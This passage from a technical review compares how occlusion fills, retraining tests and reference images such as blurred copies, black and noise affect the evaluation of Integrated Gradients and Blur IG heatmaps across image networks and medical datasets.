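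This fill balanced removal and familiarity better than the others, and it looked very different for different networks. However, the search may not find the best possible image. An image that is neutral as a whole may also stop being neutral when the test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, where they have borders and unrelated surroundings.

### Removing pixels in both orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, keep the ordinary fills and change the score. They run the test twice with the same fill, removing the most important patches first in the first run and the least important first in the second. Their symmetric relevance gain is the area under the second run's curve minus the area under the first's.

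Subtracting one area from the other cancels R, the area that a random ranking gets, which depends on how badly the fill disturbs the network. With a mild fill, R might be 0.8. A perfect heatmap could then improve on random by up to 0.8 when the most important patches are replaced first, but by only 0.2 when the least important are. With a harsh fill and R = 0.2, these limits are reversed. Adding the two improvements gives (R − most first) + (least first − R), which equals least first − most first.

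They compared 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet pictures, combining five fills, four patch counts and two ResNet50 models. Removing the most important patches first gave 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least important first gave 23. The combined score gave only 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Its magnitude is also stable, so researchers can average it over several fills without one dominating.

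The cancellation removes the effect of the fill's overall harshness but not its bias towards certain patterns. In the two-pixel example, the combined score still favours the second pixel with a black fill and the first with a blurred fill. Picard and colleagues tested ten fills and twelve attribution methods and found that the combined score's rankings still changed with the fill. They suggest that the earlier study had included too few fills that remove a lot of information. That study used the mean colour, pieces of other training pictures, colours from the same picture, and two kinds of inpainting, again without Gaussian blur.

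Blücher and colleagues also tested whether an explanation scores better when it uses the same fill as the test. They computed Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many combinations of visible patches, with each of four fills, then scored each set of values with all four. Matching fills gave the best combined score in three of the four tests and a close second in the other. When the test inpainted patches from their surroundings, matched Shapley values scored 0.47, the worst mismatch 0.40, and the best other method 0.35. Matching therefore raised the score, but Shapley values won that test even with mismatched fills.

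In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) compared their attribution method with an established rival on 1,000 held-out ImageNet pictures, using the same two-order score. When they filled the removed pixels with the mean colour, their method was significantly better on both versions of the network, leading by 0.28 on the smaller and 0.09 on the larger. When they blurred the removed pixels instead (σ = 10), using the same heatmaps, the leads shrank to roughly 0.06 and 0.03, and the verdicts changed to "non-inferior" and "equivalent". They had tuned both methods on the mean-colour test, which may have made that test's results look more decisive.

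Their results also show a limit to the circularity argument. On the mean-colour test with the smaller network, IG scored only 0.42 with a mean-colour reference but 2.54 with noise references. Using the same fill for the reference and the test therefore doesn't guarantee first place in a real network, as it does in a linear model. One possible reason is that this test ranked pixels by the absolute size of their attributions, which puts strongly negative pixels near the front.

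### Combining blur and noise in one fill

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues address the same problem of conflicting rankings. Their test, ROAD, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The average avoids the hard outline of a constant fill. Trędowicz and colleagues report ROAD results for both removal orders and add a separate deletion test with a mean-colour fill, so readers can see whether a method's lead depends on the fill.

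Testing with several fills is less helpful when the explanation method has trained on them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) trains a network to produce heatmaps that do well on deletion and insertion curves, choosing zero, noise or blur fills at random for each batch. The blur has σ = 5, but its window is only 11 pixels wide, so its effective σ is about 2.9 pixels and it leaves roughly half the contrast of patterns with a 17-pixel period. A good score with these fills shows that the training worked, while testing with a much wider blur would show whether the ranking holds when coarser shapes disappear too.

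### Retraining the network

Altered pictures may be unfamiliar to a network, so Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, a test that trains a new network on them. The tester computes heatmaps for the whole dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, and trains the new network on what is left. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the heatmaps found the important pixels. In the original experiments, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

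Sturmfels and colleagues describe how this test can give a correct heatmap a bad score. Suppose two features always occur together and the network uses only the first. An accurate heatmap marks the first feature, but after that feature is removed, a new network learns to use the second, so accuracy hardly falls and the heatmap looks useless.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, identifies another leak. Removing the 90% of pixels with the highest attributions leaves those with the most negative attributions, which often lie on the object. A feature can raise the raw score for "husky" a little and the score for "wolf" a lot, which lowers the probability of "husky". Its attribution is then negative, although it still helps a retrained network recognise huskies.

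One proposed alternative is to keep the highest-ranked pixels and measure how well the network performs with them. To save time and stay close to the original network, the fastest version retrains only the last layer on a tenth of the data, which is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, the network is also less able to learn features it didn't use before.

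On three small image collections, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG all did worse than random under ROAR. IG consistently came first when the test kept the top pixels instead of removing them. Cai and colleagues take this as support for the new tests, because they expected IG to do best on theoretical grounds. This support is weak because it judges the tests by whether they rank the expected method first. The results also did not always match the expectation, since IG did barely better than random on a transformer trained on ImageNet.

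IG had a further advantage in the small experiments because the test filled the removed pixels with IG's own reference. Cai and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that an attribution only has meaning relative to its reference and that a different fill would bias the test. The argument is reasonable for checking whether IG correctly explains the change from a given reference. But comparing a blurred reference with a black one requires scoring both sets of heatmaps with both fills, even with retraining.

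## How results differ from those with black or uniform references

Few published comparisons change only the reference. Most compare Blur IG with black-reference IG, which changes both the starting image and the path. A large difference in results in one study can disappear or reverse in another.

### The first scores for Blur IG

Xu and colleagues scored heatmaps by how well they matched regions people had drawn, so their test needs no fill. They used 9,684 ImageNet pictures with boxes around the objects, and the network Inception-v1. They also used 141 photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, with the lesions outlined. Their AUC score is the chance that a random pixel inside the region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Their F1 score is higher when a heatmap covers the region without marking much else.

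| Method | ImageNet AUC | ImageNet F1 | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, noise references | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| IG, black | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, average of black and white | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.293 |

On ImageNet, Blur IG beats black-reference IG by 0.028 in AUC. Averaging the heatmaps for a black and a white reference gives two thirds of that gain without any blurring. XRAI groups these averaged attributions into image segments, which it finds without using the network. That raises the AUC to 0.836, a gain almost four times Blur IG's lead over black. Since the grouping adds no information about the network, box scores must partly depend on how fully a heatmap fills in the object, so a lead of 0.028 is weak evidence that one heatmap describes the network better than another.

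The retina scores do not clearly separate the references. The AUCs for noise, black and Blur IG are within 0.004 of each other, while noise has the highest F1 and Blur IG the lowest.

### Colour bias and shape bias

The heatmaps differ most clearly in what they emphasise. Xu and colleagues explain one photograph of a baboon in three ways. IG with a black reference highlights the light parts of the animal. IG with a greyscale copy of the photograph as its reference highlights the pink face and rump, because the two images differ only in colour. Blur IG highlights the outline of the head and limbs. Xu and colleagues describe IG as biased towards colour and Blur IG as biased towards shape.

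Both biases follow from the formulas, so the baboon example shows how the methods work but reveals little about the network. All three heatmaps explain the same prediction. The greyscale reference would be more useful for checking whether the network uses the pink face, and Blur IG could easily miss this.

The same caution applies to a retina photograph in which overexposure had left a bright spot on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. IG with a noise reference highlighted the spot along with real lesions, whereas Blur IG highlighted the lesions but not the spot. Xu and colleagues count highlighting the spot as an error, but they do not report covering it to see whether the prediction changed. An overexposed pixel is as far as possible from the average of uniform noise, while the inside of an evenly bright spot changes little along most of the blur path. The two heatmaps could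 therefore differ even if the network made some use of the spot.

In another example, the network correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Only Blur IG highlighted the printed label on the packaging, while IG and Grad-CAM highlighted the top of the container. Xu and colleagues then found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour, but without the printed label, as "water jug". This supports the Blur IG heatmap and is a better check than in the earlier example, because it does not rely on an attribution method. However, it is a single case, and blurring favours fine, high-contrast detail such as printed text.

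### Separating the reference from the path

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* includes a small experiment, using ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet pictures, that changes only the reference and keeps each method's rule for building the path. The scores are DiffID (insertion minus deletion), so higher is better. Guided IG is a variant that first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients.

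| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Replacing a black reference with a blurred copy of the image almost doubles the score of ordinary IG. Using the mean colour, which contains no shapes, gives nearly four fifths of the same improvement, so most of the gain comes from avoiding black. Guided IG does best with the mean colour and Spectral IG with black, so no single reference is best for every path.

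The choice of reference also changes how the methods compare. Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 with a black reference, but by 0.010 with a blurred copy. A study that gives every method a black reference treats them equally, but its ranking may not hold for other references.

In the article's main comparison, again with ResNet18 on ImageNet, Blur IG scored 0.312 and black-reference IG scored 0.159. IG along a straight line from a blurred copy scored 0.304, so at least on this test, nearly all of Blur IG's advantage seems to come from its starting image rather than from the order in which it restores the frequencies.

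The article does not state which fill its insertion and deletion tests used. It cites the RISE protocol, in which insertion starts from a blurred picture. Starting this way would favour a blurred reference.

Blur IG has a higher DiffID than black-reference IG in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and network in the main comparison. Its average lead is 0.13 on ImageNet and 0.15 on pet breeds, but only 0.03 on flower species. Nearly all of the flower lead comes from ResNet18; with the other two networks the methods are practically tied. Flowers often have broad petals of an even colour, and a blurred path gives attribution mainly to their edges. This may explain the smaller lead, but not why ResNet18 is an exception.

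Tests without a fill gave similar results on ImageNet. Blur IG was better at finding a point on the object. Its strongest attribution fell on the object in 65% of cases, compared with 58% for black-reference IG. But it was no better at showing how far the object extends. The average overlap between the whole heatmap and the object's box was 0.484 for Blur IG and 0.481 for IG.

### Eleven other networks

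*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared the same two methods on newer networks and found neither better overall. It used random samples of ImageNet pictures and 200 steps per explanation. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Blur IG and the second is for IG with a black reference. Overlap compares the heatmap with the exact outline of the object, averaged over many cut-off levels, which is why the values are so low.

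| Network | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy-information (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Overlap (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.310, 0.395 | 0.635, 0.684 | 0.430, 0.388 | 0.064, 0.078 |
| EfficientNet | 0.372, 0.359 | 0.824, 0.788 | 0.457, 0.477 | 0.063, 0.064 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.179, 0.169 | 0.667, 0.602 | 0.457, 0.467 | 0.068, 0.083 |
| ViT-Base | 0.569, 0.535 | 0.827, 0.815 | 0.654, 0.649 | 0.066, 0.054 |
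| EVA-02 | 0.537, 0.561 | 0.842, 0.874 | 0.711, 0.726 | 0.054, 0.053 |
| DeiT3 | 0.528, 0.644 | 0.741, 0.851 | 0.694, 0.679 | 0.047, 0.021 |

Blur IG wins 9 of the 18 comparisons in the first three columns. It wins only half of the accuracy-information comparisons, even though that test starts from a blurred picture, which should help it. On overlap, black-reference IG leads on the three networks built mainly from convolutions, and Blur IG leads on the three transformers.

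That split disappeared when the team repeated the tests on pet breeds with five other networks, two of them transformers. Black-reference IG had the better overlap, insertion and accuracy-information scores on all five, though Blur IG had the better deletion score on three.

The pet results contradict those in the previous article, where Blur IG had higher insertion scores than black-reference IG on the same dataset with all three networks. With ResNet18, for example, Blur IG scored 0.62 and black-reference IG scored 0.52. For ResNet-50, Myana and colleagues report 0.110 for Blur IG and 0.113 for IG. The networks differ, and so may the fills and the code. The previous article used a maximum blur of σ = 35, whereas Myana and colleagues do not give a maximum or say how they spaced the steps. Both settings can change a Blur IG heatmap considerably, so differences between the two versions of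 Blur IG may partly explain the disagreement.

### Stability, the difference that persists

On all eleven networks, Blur IG heatmaps change less than black-reference IG heatmaps when the picture changes slightly. Myana and colleagues added small random changes to each picture 50 times and recorded the largest change in the heatmap. That change was 4 to 14 times as large for black-reference IG as for Blur IG on the six ImageNet networks, and 4 to 9 times as large on the five pet networks.

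Part of this advantage comes from scale, because a heatmap with smaller values also changes less. A second measure corrects for this by dividing the change by the size of the heatmap's values. Blur IG still does better on every network, but the ratio ranges from 11.5 for EVA-02 to only 1.04 for the vision transformer on pets.

The blur itself probably explains much of the rest. Gaussian blur reduces the standard deviation of independent random changes to about 0.28/σ of its original value. At σ = 3, less than a tenth of the disturbance is left, so for much of the path Blur IG computes gradients on images that the disturbance has hardly altered. On the straight line from black, half of the disturbance is present at the midpoint.

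Stability matters to anyone who has to act on a heatmap, but it doesn't show that the heatmap is right. An edge detector that never runs the network would also be very stable. Blur IG's stability also requires more computing time, since each step took about six times as long as a step of IG.

### Twelve references for a different method

Myana and colleagues also varied the reference, but for their own method, Entropy-Regularized IG, instead of IG. Their method measures how much the score changes at each step of the path and divides that change among the pixels according to their squared gradients. Unlike IG, it does not multiply by the input minus the reference. A pixel that matches the reference can therefore still receive credit, and the reference can affect the result only through the images along the path.

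The experiment is useful because it shows how much the path images matter when the usual blind spot is absent. On ResNet101, they matter very little for the most common references. Overlap with the object was 0.162 for black, 0.154 for a blurred copy, 0.166 for uniform noise and 0.158 for Gaussian noise. On the transformer EVA-02, the same four references gave 0.132, 0.097, 0.091 and 0.032.

Different tests can also favour different references on the same network. On EVA-02, uniform noise raised the insertion score by 4.5% compared with black and lowered overlap by 31%. On ResNet101, it lowered insertion by 7% and gave the best overlap of all twelve references. The only pattern Myana and colleagues found on both networks was that the uniform colours scored close to black on fidelity and localisation. With ordinary IG, however, replacing black with the mean colour raised the score from 0.156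 to 0.272. This difference suggests that uniform colours affect IG mainly through the factor xᵢ − rᵢ, although the two studies used different networks and scores.

### Birds made of known parts

The largest gap between Blur IG and black-reference IG appears on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds built from separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. Testers can therefore remove one part at a time, and they know which parts each species shares with the bird in the picture.

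The target-sensitivity test checks whether an explanation changes correctly when the target species changes. Suppose a bird has the beak and wings of species A and the tail and feet of species B. The tester explains the score for A, then the score for B, and adds up the attributions on each part. The beak and wings should receive more in the explanation for A than in the one for B, and the tail and feet should receive less. The result is the share of these comparisons that are correct, so guessing gives about 0.5.

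A second test, single deletion, uses explanations of only the predicted species. It checks whether the parts with the most attribution are also the ones whose removal lowers the score most. A result of 0.5 means no correlation, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Network | Target sensitivity, Blur IG | Target sensitivity, IG | Single deletion, Blur IG | Single deletion, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
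| VGG16 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Blur IG scores close to chance on target sensitivity. Its heatmaps must change with the species, because identical heatmaps would fail every comparison and score 0, but they don't change in the right direction much more often than chance.

One possible reason is that the birds' parts have largely uniform colours, and Blur IG gives little credit inside flat areas, but this alone does not seem to be enough to explain the result. Myana and colleagues do not test this, so the reasoning here is inference. Each comparison concerns the same part of the same picture, so the pixels change in the same way along the path for both species, and only the gradients differ. If flat colour halved both sums, the larger one would still be larger.

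The test includes a margin of about two pixels around each part, which could make flat colour more harmful. As the blur narrows, pixels just inside and just outside an edge change in opposite directions. If the gradients on both sides are similar, their contributions largely cancel, and small irregularities could determine which sum is larger.

Alternatively, the networks may respond erratically to blurred birds, which may look very unlike the sharp pictures they learned from. The scores for A and B could then rise and fall along the path for reasons unrelated to the parts, and completeness requires Blur IG to distribute these changes among the pixels too. Guided IG provides limited evidence that the path is the cause. It starts from black, as IG does, but does not follow a straight path, and its target sensitivity is only 0.66 to 0.78.

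On ViT-B, Blur IG still ranks the parts about as well as IG, as measured by single-deletion scores. However, this may require no information about the species, since large parts can collect more attribution and also matter more when removed. Giving the parts a fine texture and retraining the networks would directly test the flat-colour explanation. If that explanation is right, target sensitivity should rise sharply.

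### Medical images

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary IG on medical images, changing only the reference. They used chest X-rays, brain scans and manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus and displays it as an image. They compared each heatmap with the diseased region marked in the dataset. The first number in each cell is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the strongest attributions lie inside that region. The percentage is the share of all attribution that falls outside the region.

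| Reference for IG | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.19, 85% | 0.12, 92% | 0.39, 65% |
| White | 0.15, 88% | 0.15, 90% | 0.21, 84% |
| Blurred copy, σ = 20 | 0.12, 89% | 0.14, 87% | 0.21, 81% |
| Uniform noise | 0.09, 92% | 0.07, 94% | 0.21, 82% |
| Generated healthy version | 0.23, 75% | 0.15, 85% | 0.44, 60% |

The blurred copy does better than black on chest X-rays and worse on the other two. Uniform noise does worse than black on all three. The blur was fairly mild because the images were 512 pixels wide. It was equivalent to σ ≈ 9 on an image 224 pixels wide.

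A black reference gives no attribution to black pixels, which can help with the brain scans. The area around the head is black, so none of it can be a false positive. A noise reference differs from this background everywhere and can scatter attributions across it. If the tumour is a broad bright patch, a blurred reference also gives little attribution to its interior.

Choosing a reference based only on the colour of the diseased area fails for manometry. Disease can appear there as missing pressure, which the image shows as low values. Geiger and colleagues point out that a black reference should hide those areas, but it scored higher than white, blurred or noisy references.

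The reference in the last row is a healthy version of each patient's image, generated by a diffusion model. It beats black, blurred and noisy references on all three datasets. It represents the absence of the disease, which is a more specific kind of missing information than the absence of detail or colour. However, few photographs of everyday objects have an obvious "healthy" version.

Matching an expert's outline does not prove that a heatmap is faithful to the network, which may use evidence elsewhere in the image. Deletion tests did not solve this problem. Geiger and colleagues took the heatmaps made with a black reference and erased everything outside the marked regions. If deletion scores measured agreement with the diseased region, these edited heatmaps should have scored well, but they did not do so on any dataset. Either the networks used other areas or the replaced pixels disturbed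 them, and the experiment could not show which.

Morasso and colleagues describe a brain imaging study in which Dolci and colleagues ran IG with black, Gaussian noise, uniform noise and mixed noise references, and found that the attributions depended on the reference.

### Planting the evidence in a known frequency band

Most of these tests do not show what the network used. A test could avoid this problem by making the correct answer depend on patterns of a known spatial frequency, then checking whether each reference produces the right attribution for those patterns. No published test of this kind appears to compare blurred, noisy and black reference images.

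*CENDRe* (2026) comes closest, with a benchmark for time series such as sensor readings. Each class has its own frequency band, and the benchmark adds five sine waves from that band to a base signal. A harder version also adds a strong band that carries no information about the class, which a good explanation should leave out. The benchmark tests methods that extract the recurring patterns a network relies on, so it does not involve reference images.

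An image version could put coarse stripes with a 100-pixel period in the top half of a picture and fine stripes with a 20-pixel period in the bottom half. Suppose a linear model gives both patterns equal weight and ignores average brightness. With any uniform reference, IG gives each half 50% of the credit. With a blurred reference at σ = 20, which keeps 45% of the coarse stripes' contrast, the top half gets about 35%. Averaging over many uniform-noise references would restore the equal split. Trained networks could produce different figures, and measuring the difference would show whether the predicted bias matters in practice.

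The main difficulty is making sure the network uses the planted pattern. *CENDRe* avoids a multichannel version of its frequency test because a convolutional network would probably learn local shapes in the signal instead of the intended bands. Similarly, a network trained on striped images could respond to a single edge, which contains many frequencies. Before comparing heatmaps, a tester would have to filter the planted band out of the test images and confirm that accuracy falls to chance.
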